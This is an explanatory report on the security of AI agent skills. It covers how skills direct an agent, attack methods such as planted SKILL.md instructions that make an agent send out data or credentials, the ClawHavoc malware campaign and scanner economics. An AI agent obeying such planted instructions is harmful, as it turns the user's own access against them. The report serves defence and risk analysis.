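# Scanning agent skills before installation: costs, methods and limits

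## What an agent skill is and what installing one allows

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs, that an AI agent loads to perform a particular kind of task. An AI agent here is software in which a large language model works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line, the file system and the internet. Skills supply procedures the agent lacks, such as how one company lays out its invoices or how to fill in a PDF form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched the feature in October 2025, and agents from other companies now read the same format.

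Anyone can write a skill, and public marketplaces offer tens of thousands of them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Skills*, warned that the feature lets Claude execute code and that users should "stick to trusted sources to keep your data safe". That advice is of little use to someone who has found a promising skill by an unknown author. The user or the marketplace can examine the skill before it is installed. The alternative is to install skills freely and deal with bad ones once they cause damage. The choice depends first on what a skill can do once installed.

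### From publication to execution

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires this file to open with a short block of labelled fields, called the frontmatter, that includes a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The instructions follow in ordinary text and can take any form. The author may also include scripts that the agent can run, reference files that it can read, and assets such as templates alongside SKILL.md.

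An invented example is a skill called meeting-minutes, which turns rough notes into tidy minutes. Its SKILL.md explains the layout, with decisions at the top, then actions, each with a name and a deadline. A short Python script sorts the actions by date. A reference file holds the wording rules for formal board minutes, which most meetings do not need.

Before any user's agent reads the folder, the author publishes it on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw requires publishers to have an account at least one week old on GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each upload creates a version record that nobody can change, and a public page shows the files, the owner, the download count and the status of any security scan.

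Installing a skill just means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills, as Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that place can be a directory in the user's home folder. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a newly added skill takes effect in the running session without a restart. The operating system grants no new permission during installation.

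An agent loads a skill in stages. When a session starts, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). When the user asks the agent to clean up Tuesday's notes, the model matches the request to the skill's description and loads all of SKILL.md, which the format's designers recommend keeping under 5,000 tokens. The skill's text then stays in the model's working context alongside the user's own words. The agent opens the file on board minutes only if a task requires it, and cleaning up Tuesday's notes does not.

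During execution, the agent reads the notes, writes a new document and runs the sorting script through the command line, all under the user's account. The script could therefore open any file that the agent's session can open, though meeting-minutes does not use this wider access. Pandey and colleagues say that installing a skill gives it authority, meaning the standing to direct the agent, and they stress that it adds no privilege the session did not already have. To the operating system, the user's own agent is doing things the user is allowed to do. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program whose legitimate powers someone else turns against its owner.

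A skill's author can extend this authority in ways a user may not expect. The format includes an optional field called allowed-tools. In Claude Code, the agent may use the tools listed there without asking the user while the skill is active, and unlisted tools remain available. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 marketplace listings with readable frontmatter declared any tools, and 457 of those declared less than their files could do. Claude Code also lets an author embed a command in SKILL.md, a feature the shared format lacks. The program runs the command and replaces it with its output before the model sees the text. Anthropic's example is a harmless command that fetches recent code changes, but a harmful command would also run before the model could refuse it.

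All of this applies to agents that run on the user's machine. When developers call Claude through the Messages API, skills instead run inside a code-execution container, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*. A bad skill could still misuse any data the developer sends into the container, but the developer's home folder is not in it.

### Text that the agent carries out

Part of the danger is familiar, because ordinary software packages also come from strangers and run with the user's privileges. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) compares skill marketplaces with package libraries and app stores and finds the same problems in both: abandoned projects, weak authentication of publishers, and passwords left in files.

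Skills differ from packages in how their text is used. A package's documentation is written for people, so a false statement in it can mislead a reader but doesn't affect what the computer does. SKILL.md is also documentation, but the agent carries out its instructions. Suppose somebody adds a sentence to meeting-minutes telling the agent to send a copy of all minutes to an outside address for archiving. The sorting script is unchanged and the folder contains no new program, so a virus scanner that looks for harmful executables finds nothing, yet the agent sends the minutes outside the company. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that the operating system never executes such an attack, which relies instead on the agent's tendency to follow instructions.

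Existing defences against prompt injection (commands hidden in a web page or document that a model reads) work poorly on skills because they rely on separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. A skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to obey, so a harmful line in it is trusted as much as the rest.

Most skills on the sites studied contain no scripts. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one script in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those on GitHub and on two other marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. A check limited to script files would have nothing to examine in skills without scripts, even though their SKILL.md files can include commands for the agent to run.

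Harm can also start in the frontmatter. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, treats metadata as a separate place to hide an attack, because a description can be worded so that the agent picks the skill for tasks where it does not belong. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on mismatches between a skill's documentation and its code, since the agent chooses a skill by its description and then runs its scripts without examining them. It compares two sets, D(s), the capabilities that the documentation of skill s declares, and C(s), the capabilities that its code implements. Each capability pairs a resource with a level of access. For meeting-minutes, both sets contain reading the notes and writing one document. The user has not knowingly accepted any capability that is in C(s) but missing from D(s).

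### Hosted and listed marketplaces

Some marketplaces, such as ClawHub, host skills, meaning that they store the files and distribute them directly. Others only list skills, with a name, a description and a link to a GitHub repository, from which the user's computer fetches the files. Skills.sh and SkillsMP are both listing sites, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that SkillsMP indexes public GitHub repositories. SkillsDirectory is also a listing site. It offers downloads from its own website, but its command-line tool fetches the files from GitHub.

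Holzbauer and colleagues report that on 9 March 2026, ClawHub held 18,412 skills, SkillsDirectory listed 36,109 and Skills.sh listed 86,800. These counts can't simply be added together, because the sites often point to the same repositories. The marketplace indexes also included 21,800 skills that were no longer in the repositories when the researchers tried to fetch them. After removing duplicates and adding skills they found directly on GitHub, the researchers had 238,180 distinct skills.

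Counts of available skills go out of date quickly. Pandey and colleagues cite two crawls of SkillsMP, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. Etteib and colleagues collected 30,228 skills from ClawHub at some point in 2026, which suggests that ClawHub had grown well beyond its March size. They also collected 102,194 skills from another marketplace, LobeHub.

How a skill is stored matters more for checking it than its size does. ClawHub's version records are fixed, so users of a version receive the same files that the scanner examined. A listing that points to a repository delivers whatever the repository holds on the day of the download, and the owner may have edited it since the scan. If the owner has renamed the GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and supply different files under the old listing. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121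 listed skills that depended on seven repositories open to this kind of takeover, one of them with 2,032 downloads. They reserved the account names themselves and informed the platforms. Hosting the files prevents such takeovers, but a fixed version can still be harmful from the start.

### Malicious, vulnerable and dual-use skills

A malicious skill is one that somebody wrote or altered to harm its user, the user's systems or the agent's intended operation. The definition includes altered skills because the original author may have done nothing wrong, as when someone hijacks a repository.

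A vulnerable skill has a weakness that others could exploit, though its author meant no harm. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials that authors had left in published skills, and anyone who read the files could have used those accounts at the owners' expense. Loose dependencies are another common weakness. Of the 2,871 listings in Pandey and colleagues' corpus that relied on outside components, 2,830 left at least one without a fixed version, so the skill can change when someone else's code does, even if its author does nothing.

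Dual-use skills are attack tools that do not attack the person who installs them. Security testers use them with permission, but criminals can use them too.

Plain mistakes, such as a coding error that makes a script delete the wrong folder, fall outside all three classes because nobody intended the harm or exploited anything.

None of the three terms describes how much a skill can do. Pandey and colleagues treat capability separately from threat. Half of the 6,309 listings they scanned contained evidence that the skill could run shell commands, and 13% that it could reach credentials, but their scanner judged only 338 malicious or suspicious. Of the 1,621 listings at the two highest levels of exposure, a score for how far a skill's capabilities reach, 1,306 were judged benign. These verdicts come from language models, and the scanner has had no outside evaluation. Metano Labs, where three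 of the five authors work, builds and operates it. The authors did read 140 randomly chosen listings with benign verdicts in full and found no missed threats. So a powerful skill is usually benign, and a check that flags skills for their capabilities alone will raise many false alarms.

The definitions look tidy until they meet particular skills.

A secret-scanning tool searches a project for passwords and keys that developers have accidentally left in its files. Its instructions name the files a thief would want, and its test folder contains sample credentials. Etteib and colleagues found such test files, whose credentials did not work, among their detector's false alarms. They also confirmed as malicious a skill that posed as a deployment helper, gathered every credential file in the project and uploaded them all without asking. Both tools read secrets, but they differ in where the secrets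 go and whether the user knows. The legitimate scanner would be vulnerable if its author had used working keys as samples, and dual-use if it were a tool for searching other people's systems.

An API key identifies a customer to an online service, and a skill that works with such a service normally has to send one. Pandey and colleagues describe a hypothetical script that reads a report, takes a token from the user's settings and sends the report to an external service. In their corpus, 397 listings combined access to credentials with access to the network. They hold that this combination deserves a reviewer's attention but does not by itself establish malicious intent. In their example, the reviewer has to find out how sensitive the report is, what the token permits and whether the destination is the right one. Sending a key over an encrypted connection to the service that issued it is normal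 use, but knowingly sending it to anyone else is theft. A tiny change can redirect the key. In a stock-analysis skill described by Etteib and colleagues, one line of configuration routed all requests through a server whose operator could read them.

The installer is the hardest of these cases. Its instructions direct the agent to download a script from the web and run it, which plenty of legitimate software also requires. Inspecting the skill's folder can't show whether this is safe, because the script is stored elsewhere and may change. If the author fixes the version and supplies a hash, a short fingerprint that confirms the contents, the skill can be benign. If somebody else could take over the download address, the skill is vulnerable. If the script is harmful, the skill is malicious, even if every file in the folder looks harmless. Etteib and colleagues put 34 of their 82 disguised malicious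 skills in this group, one fewer than under credential theft. Blocking all such installers would stop many of the disguised malicious skills they found, but it would also block the legitimate installers.

People who can see the whole skill also disagree about these cases. Two of the same authors independently reviewed 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive or dual-use and 27 as false alarms. They still disagreed on the remaining 121, a third of the sample. Marketplace scanners are no more consistent, flagging from 6% to 46.8% of skills in the survey by Holzbauer and colleagues. A flag is therefore best treated as an alert rather than a finding of malice.

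### Checks, incidents and four measures

A pre-installation check is any examination of a skill that finishes before a user's agent can load it. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, the guide to the company's scanner SkillSpector, describes the purpose as answering "should this skill be installed?" SkillSpector accepts a folder, a zip file or a repository address. It applies fixed rules by default and can add a language model that compares the skill's claims with what its code appears to do. A marketplace's own scan also counts if it finishes in time. Guo and colleagues describe ClawHub's scanning as taking place after publication, so it is a pre-installation check only for users who install a skill after its scan ends.

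Incident response begins when somebody discovers harm. It consists of removing the skill, notifying the people who installed it, replacing exposed credentials, investigating what happened and repairing the damage. The ClawHavoc campaign required this kind of work. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) cites a count of 341 malicious skills in that campaign by the security company Koi Security.

Judging a check requires four measures. The counts come from a comparison in which Etteib and colleagues ran their own detector, Locate-and-Judge, on 78 skills that human reviewers had classified.

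| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 62 | 7 | 69 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 65 | 13 | 78 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the check flags, here 62 of 65 (95%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flags, here 7 of 13 (54%). Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, here 62 of 69 (90%). Prevalence is the share of all skills in the group that are malicious, here 65 of 78 (83%).

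In this example, the detector reached a precision of 90% despite flagging more than half of the benign skills, because the sample contained so few of them. On the same 78 skills, SkillSpector had a slightly higher precision, 93%, but caught only 13 of the 65 malicious ones. The researchers drew the sample from skills that their own detection runs had already flagged, which explains why so many were malicious. This also favours their detector on recall, since malicious skills that had raised no alarm never entered the sample. In a marketplace where most skills are benign, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce a far lower precision.

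## What response after an incident can and cannot undo

Checking a skill before installation is worthwhile only if responding afterwards would be too late to prevent or undo some of the harm. This would be the case if a malicious skill can do harm the first time an agent uses it, some of that harm is permanent, and people usually discover that the skill is malicious after some users have already run it. If all three premises hold, even an excellent response leaves losses that a successful check would have prevented. If any of them is false, response may be enough. For example, users could safely delete a skill that did nothing harmful in its first month, provided somebody exposed it within that month.

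### Harm at first use

Malicious packages in ordinary software registries usually attack even earlier, during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study of PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, reports that 94.4% of malicious packages attacked at that point and another 4.2% when a program imported them. Installing a package can run its author's code, whereas installing a skill only copies a folder, so deleting the folder undoes everything until the agent first loads the skill. That may happen within minutes if the user installed the skill for a task at hand.

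Most of the malicious skills that researchers found on ClawHub in early 2026 needed at most one use to do damage. They listed a required helper program that was itself the malware, so the damage came before the skill had done anything for its user. Two skills for the betting site Polymarket did work as advertised, but an ordinary market search triggered a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine.

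Other malicious skills cause harm slowly. Unit 42 (2026), the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill called money-radar that posed as a financial product adviser. On each use, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's site and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. A single use does the victim little harm, perhaps leading to a poor choice of broker, and deleting the skill after a month still prevents most of the harm. The premise is therefore much weaker for schemes like this one than for theft or the takeover of a machine.

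### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-documented test of all three premises began in the last week of January 2026. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them, about 12%, malicious. Oren Yomtov led the research, working with an OpenClaw bot and validating each finding himself. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video summarisers, stock-price tools and software updaters. Another 29 had names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Their documentation looked professional and included a prerequisites section. Windows users who followed that section got a program that recorded their keystrokes. Mac users got Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, more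 than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram chats, server login keys, and files from the desktop and documents folders.

Paul McCarty, a researcher who publishes on a community site for supply-chain security, independently found the same attack. In OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), he counted 386 malicious skills from seven accounts, one of which had published 354. He found the first within a few minutes of looking. Many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. Anyone who read those files on the day of publication could have seen the commands, so ClawHavoc is an unusually favourable example for early checks. The Polymarket skills would have been harder to catch because the hidden command was among hundreds of lines of working code.

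Discovery came fairly quickly. According to the timeline in Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese security company, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, mass uploads began on 31 January and Koi disclosed the attack on 1 February. Removal took longer. McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team several times, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) reports his account that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that he had too much to do to address the issue. On 5 February, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, reported that 8 of the 76 malicious skills they had confirmed were still available. One was the skill from 27 January, which had by then been online for nine days, four of them after the public disclosure. (Koi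 counts that skill as part of a separate, smaller campaign.)

Estimates of the campaign's size vary with who counted and when. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, analysed 314 skills from the most active account and found all of them malicious. McCarty counted 354 from the same account, and Antiy counted 677. Antiy searched the marketplace's history, including skills that ClawHub had already taken down, and counted at least 1,184 in total by 5 February. Koi raised its total to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. All of these companies sell security products and gain from alarming figures, but they agree on the main accounts and on how the attack worked.

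ClawHub first added a button for reporting skills. According to The Hacker News, a signed-in user can have up to 20 active reports, and the site automatically hides any skill that more than three users have reported. Several people must therefore notice a problem before the rule protects anyone. Antiy called the measure necessary but far from sufficient, and argued for automated analysis backed by a dedicated response team. OpenClaw soon added scanning by VirusTotal, promised a formal process for security reports with fixed response times, and appointed the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly as lead adviser.

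Nobody has established how many people ClawHavoc harmed or how much they lost. Neither Koi nor OpenSourceMalware reports how many machines were infected or how much was stolen. Download counts are the nearest substitute. McCarty found almost 7,000 downloads for the most active account, and Antiy found 14,285 for 60 skills from another account that were still online on 5 February. These counts are an unreliable measure of harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate them, and a person who downloaded a skill may never have followed its instructions.

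Before he joined the project, O'Reilly published a demonstration skill with a backdoor and inflated its download count to make it look popular. Paubox (2026), an email-security company, reports that 16 developers in seven countries downloaded such a test skill within eight hours. Sixteen is far fewer than the published counts, but these were real people, and a discovery process that takes days would not have reached them in time.

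### What each stage of response recovers

Discovering an incident does not undo any damage, but no later step can start without it. In ClawHavoc, outside researchers discovered the incident, and the marketplace had to confirm their reports before acting.

Removing a skill from the marketplace protects people who have not yet installed it, but everyone else still has a copy of the folder, and other sites may have copies too. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in major mirrors of PyPI, the sites that copy its contents, and McCarty found most of the ClawHavoc skills still in ClawHub's public GitHub repository on 3 February. Attackers can also publish again. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill named clawhub, which had 7,743 downloads when the security company's researchers identified it on 2 February. The marketplace took it down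 the next day. Later that day, the researchers found a renamed copy, which had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning. More than three months after the first disclosures, Unit 42 found the campaign's original server still active.

Notification is meant to reach the users whom removal does not help. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a public warning from Thailand's computer emergency team, appeared on 4 February, eight days after the first malicious skill. Such warnings help users who happen to read them. Messaging each affected user would work better, but a marketplace can do that only if it has recorded who installed what. Koi offered a partial substitute, Clawdex, which checks the skills on a user's machine against Koi's list of malicious ones. It helps only users who install it,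 and they are probably more careful than most already.

Uninstalling a skill deletes its folder, so its text no longer steers the agent, but any program the skill has already started remains on the computer. Unit 42 describes fake updaters that set up scheduled jobs, which kept the attacker connected after the skill was gone. In the case Snyk reported, it told anyone who had recently followed the skill's instructions to assume that the whole computer was compromised, which in practice means wiping and rebuilding it. If the agent has long-term memory, that may need cleaning too. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, quoted by The Hacker News, warn that harmful text could stay in an agent's memory and take effect later. They were describing a possibility, whereas the damage in ClawHavoc came from ordinary malware.

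Replacing credentials shuts the thief out of the victim's accounts. Antiy advised users to change every password and token connected with OpenClaw. The user has to clean the machine first or make the changes from another one, because a program that records keystrokes will capture the new passwords too. The old credentials also have to stop working, so the United Nations University (UNU, 2026) advised victims of a later attack on a software package to revoke their secrets and issue new ones.

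Without an investigation, the victim does not know what the thief took, and so does not know which credentials to replace or whom to warn. But the evidence may be missing. Trend Micro (2026) found that the malware in that later attack deleted itself after running and left a clean decoy file in place of the evidence. UNU warned that someone who inspected the package folder afterwards would see nothing suspicious, and recommended checking logs of outgoing connections and automated builds instead. A company may keep such logs, but a person running an agent at home usually does not. Skills also make investigation harder because the agent works under the user's account, and a record that the account opened a file does not show whether the user wanted it opened.

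### Reversible and irreversible loss

What response can restore depends mostly on what the thief took.

| Loss | What response can do | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | Revoke it and issue a new one | Anything the thief did or copied with it beforehand |
| Control of the machine | Disconnect and rebuild it | Data that left the machine before then |
| Key to a cryptocurrency wallet | Move the remaining funds to a new wallet | Funds that the thief has already transferred |
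| Private documents and chat logs | Warn the people concerned | Their confidentiality |

The harm from rankaj, one of the six skills in Koi's audit outside the main campaign, was mostly reversible. The skill posed as a weather tool and sent its author a single file, which held OpenClaw's keys for paid AI services. A victim who revoked those keys within an hour might lose only the cost of some unauthorised use. The harm from Atomic Stealer was much harder to reverse. Its victims could change their passwords, but they could not undo the theft of their chats and documents, and those with cryptocurrency wallets had to move their funds before the thief did. Since 111 of the skills in Koi's audit were aimed at cryptocurrency users, many of the losses in ClawHavoc may have been permanent.

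A skill can cause harm without stealing credentials. Unit 42 describes a skill that directed agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to drive up the price of a new coin. Nothing listed above would recover that money unless the operator chose to return it.

Users also have some control over how much they can lose. Walter Haydock, founder of the consultancy StackAware, suggests in the Infosecurity Magazine report that companies run OpenClaw on a dedicated laptop or a virtual machine and keep confidential data away from it until they trust the setup. A malicious skill with access to only a test account and some public files could do little permanent damage. The second premise therefore holds for agents with access to real files and accounts, the access that makes such an agent useful.

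### Exposure times in package registries

Package registries have faced the same problem for much longer, and their exposure times vary widely. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious PyPI packages, cites one that stole Amazon cloud credentials. It was on PyPI for about three years and eight months, from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. People downloaded it 37,100 times, or roughly 840 times a month, which was few enough to attract little attention.

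The attack on Axios, which also prompted the advice from UNU, lasted about three hours. Axios is a package, distributed through the npm registry, that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions that installed a remote-control program. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), writing for the monitoring company Datadog, dates the exposure from 00:21 to 03:25 UTC. Halborn (2026), a security firm, reports that the versions were removed 2 hours and 54 minutes after release, and that the attacker had changed the account's email address and locked out its owner.

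Three hours still mattered because Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times in an average week, or about 1.8 million times every three hours. The number of victims must have been much smaller, since most of those downloads would have been of other versions, but nobody has published a reliable count. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring service found several cases among its customers, mainly on developers' workstations and in containers, the isolated environments in which companies build and run software. Exposure time alone is a poor measure of harm, since the package that lasted for years may have reached fewer machines than Axios did in three hours.

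The ClawHub skills fall between the two, with days of exposure and thousands of downloads. A skill that relies on a package without pinning its version could also pull in a malicious release from a registry, like the Axios one.

### The case for relying on response

People who prefer investing in response over early checks can cite the Axios incident. The community found the problem within hours, and anyone who updated the next day got a clean version. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, notes that companies that had pinned Axios to an earlier version were safe. If most malicious releases are removed that quickly, waiting before installation protects nearly as well as scanning.

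This argument works well for popular packages, which thousands of people and several commercial scanners watch, but not for obscure skills, which get no such scrutiny. The credential-stealing package on PyPI shows how long an unpopular package can go unnoticed, and ClawHub's malicious skills stayed up for days even after researchers had publicly named them. Known exposure times also leave out the packages and skills that nobody has caught yet, whose exposure is still growing. Fast discovery usually means that somebody examined the files soon after publication, and the same examination a few hours earlier would have protected the first users too.

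Another argument is that credentials, the usual target, can be revoked. For a skill like rankaj, that is nearly enough. But it works only if the victim discovers the theft and revokes the credentials before the thief uses them, and it covers only credentials. It can also take a lot of work. After the Axios incident, UNU's list included access keys for cloud services, databases and GitHub, as well as the keys for logging in to servers, and UNU told anyone who might have been exposed to assume the worst. SANS expected that companies might need weeks to assess the consequences of a few hours of exposure.

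The capacity to respond to incidents is necessary no matter what anyone scans. Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had introduced scanning, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts only after Unit 42 reported them. The publisher of money-radar could also change the products the skill recommended at any time after installation by editing a list on its own site, so no check of the original files could have shown what the skill would recommend a month later.

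Response also improves later checks. Clawdex can warn a user about a skill before installation because researchers have already identified it on someone else's machine or in the marketplace. A company that scans skills still has to pay for people who can clean machines and replace keys, so a comparison of expected costs should count only the savings from the individual incidents that scanning prevents.

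## When a check costs less than the harm it prevents

Even a cheap and fairly accurate check can cost more than it saves, because it adds a cost for every skill it examines and most of those skills are harmless. It saves money only when it stops a malicious one.

### The break-even condition

Suppose someone checks one skill picked at random from a marketplace. The skill is malicious with probability q (the prevalence), and the check flags a malicious skill with probability r (its recall). When it does, the user avoids a harm H, which is the damage that would remain after the best available response plus the cost of that response. The expected saving is q·r·H.

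The scan itself costs c whatever the result. With probability 1 − q the skill is benign, and the check flags it anyway with probability a, the false-positive rate. Each false alarm costs d, either because somebody spends time clearing the skill or because nobody gets to use it. The expected cost is c + (1 − q)·a·d, so the check pays when

q·r·H > c + (1 − q)·a·d

Dividing both sides by q·r gives the harm above which the check pays:

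H > [c + (1 − q)·a·d] / (q·r)

In this condition, H must be the average harm of the malicious skills that the check catches. That average may be lower than the average for all malicious skills if crude attacks are both easier to catch and less damaging. The condition also assumes that users heed the alerts and that a clean result does not make them careless. The formula leaves out the time people spend on correct alarms, but including it would raise the break-even harm only by d.

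### A worked example

We assume that 2 in 1,000 skills are malicious, that a scan costs one cent, and that a false alarm costs $10, the price of ten minutes of work at $60 an hour. The recall and false-positive rates come from Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), who tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. Their own system had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.08. Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner, in its default configuration, had a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.55.

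| For every 1,000 skills checked | System of Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco's scanner, default |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught, out of 2 | 1.70 | 1.82 |
| False alarms | 80 | 549 |
| Cost of scanning | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of false alarms | $798 | $5,489 |
| Break-even harm per malicious skill | about $475 | about $3,020 |

Scanning accounts for about 1% of the total cost in one column and 0.2% in the other. If scans were free, the break-even harm for the first system would fall only from $475 to $470, and if they cost ten times as much, it would rise to $530. Halving the false alarms would lower the break-even harm to about $240.

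The one-cent fee is almost certainly too low. The system gives each skill up to five minutes in an isolated environment with Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's large models, and passes the evidence to other models running on eight data-centre graphics processors. Truong-Le and colleagues did not measure the full cost. At $1 per skill, the break-even harm would rise to about $1,060, and scanning would cost slightly more than the false alarms.

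The test was also small. The system raised 5 false alarms on 60 benign skills, and using that exact fraction instead of the rounded 0.08 raises the break-even harm to $495. One more false alarm would have added almost $100.

A check can pass its break-even point and still be a worse buy than another check. If the average malicious skill does $5,000 of harm, both checks save more than they cost, but per 1,000 skills, Cisco's scanner catches only 0.12 more malicious ones and raises 469 more false alarms. Those extra alarms cost about $4,690, so the extra catches are worth it only if the average malicious skill does more than roughly $39,000 of harm.

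The same reasoning applies to the threshold at which a single check raises an alert. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score how likely a skill is to be malicious. At its ordinary threshold, the model caught 95.6% of malicious skills and flagged 3.3% of benign ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 98.9% of malicious skills and flagged 21.4% of benign ones. Under the assumptions above, the lower threshold would be worth its extra cost only if the average harm exceeded about $27,000.

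At the other extreme, a check can flag so few benign skills that its fee matters again. With a one-cent scan and a $10 false alarm, the two costs are equal when the check flags about one benign skill in 1,000. The detector Locate-and-Judge came close to this rate in a marketplace scan. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills from a collection of 134,934, and even if all but the 131 confirmed as malicious were false alarms, the false-positive rate was only 0.17%. The strict threshold that kept alarms this rare also let many malicious skills through, and the detector caught only 11 of 21 in a laboratory test. Those two rates give a break-even harm of about $25. A check that misses half of all malicious skills can therefore be a better purchase than one that misses a tenth, if it rarely flags benign skills.

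### How prevalence and the cost of a false alarm change the result

The table below gives the break-even harm for Truong-Le and colleagues' system under other assumptions, with the scan still costing one cent. Amounts above $10 are rounded to the nearest $5.

| Share of skills that are malicious | False alarm costs $1 | False alarm costs $10 | False alarm costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $1 | $7 | $35 |
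| 1% | $10 | $95 | $465 |
| 0.2% | $55 | $475 | $2,355 |
| 0.1% | $105 | $950 | $4,715 |

The top row matches ClawHub at the start of February 2026, when Koi judged about 12% of the skills there malicious. At that prevalence, a check would have been worth running to prevent almost any real harm. The bottom row is closer to later evidence. The 131 malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed were 0.1% of their collection: 48 of 30,228 on ClawHub (0.16%) and 83 of 102,194 on LobeHub (0.08%). These shares are minimums, because the detector missed some malicious skills and the reviewers left many flagged ones undecided. If the detector missed about half, as it did in the laboratory, the true share would be near the 0.2% assumed in the worked example.

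A user's risk depends on the share of malicious skills among those they are likely to install, which may differ from the share in the whole catalogue. It is probably much lower for someone who uses only well-known publishers, and it was much higher during ClawHavoc for someone searching for cryptocurrency tools. A check may therefore be worthwhile for one user but not another, even on the same marketplace with the same scanner.

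The cost of a false alarm varies at least as much. A user with ten similar skills to choose from can skip the flagged one and lose perhaps a minute, so the $1 column applies. A company that needs one particular skill has to have someone read the skill's instructions and scripts, which may take more than ten minutes. In the study by Etteib and colleagues, two reviewers with three and five years of experience in computer security disagreed on a third of the flagged skills. An hour of such a reviewer's time costs at least $50.

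Frequent false alarms also make a check less effective. Holzbauer and colleagues warn that they may confuse users and reduce their trust in the marketplaces. A user who has dismissed twenty wrong alerts is likely to dismiss a correct one too, so the check prevents less harm than its measured recall implies.

### What a scan costs

Published fees are low, but they cover different things.

| Check | Fee per skill | What the fee covers |
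|---|---|---|
| Locate-and-Judge (Etteib and colleagues) | $0.00025 | A language model's reading of up to five selected passages; excludes the small model that selects them |
| The same language model reading the whole skill (Etteib and colleagues) | $0.00056 | Model fees |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 mini as judge (Huang and colleagues) | $0.0008 to $0.0012 | SKILL.md only, through interfaces that process requests in batches |
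| GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 as judge (Huang and colleagues) | $0.0043 to $0.0088 | SKILL.md only; GPT-5.5 in batches |
| SkillSieve | about $0.006 | Model fees averaged over all skills, most of which incur none |
| VirusTotal Code Insight, as estimated for the SkillSieve comparison | about $0.01 | Analysis by one language model |
| Repository context (Holzbauer and colleagues) | $0.0097, or $0.0021 with caching | Comparison of an already flagged skill with its GitHub project; excludes the scans that flagged it |

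The SkillSieve figure is an average over three layers of checks, with the more expensive layers used only for skills that the cheaper ones can't settle. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) gives the expected fee per skill as c₁ + p₂(c₂ + p₃c₃), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of the three layers, p₂ is the share of skills that reach the second layer, and p₃ is the share of those that reach the third. The first layer runs on a $440 computer without model fees, and it cleared about 86% of 49,592 ClawHub skills. The remaining 14% cost an average of $0.04 each, or about $0.006 per skill across the whole collection. The average would be higher for a marketplace with a larger share of suspicious-looking skills.

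Huang and colleagues avoid the fee by running their own small model, which scores 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on part of one graphics processor. They do not say what the hardware costs.

None of these fees includes people's time. Locate-and-Judge spent $34 on model fees to scan 134,934 skills, and two people then reviewed the 359 flagged ones. At $10 per person per skill, that review would have cost $7,180, about 200 times the fees, so a buyer who compares scanners only by their fees could miss most of the cost.

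A marketplace that scans every new version of a skill pays the fee again at each update, as does a user who rescans before updating. At a cent per scan, a hundred versions add $1, but a hundred false alarms on the same benign skill would cost $1,000 unless someone recorded the first decision and applied it to later versions.

### How large the harm is

H is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Even for ClawHavoc, the best-documented campaign, the losses are unknown, so we can't calculate an average loss per victim.

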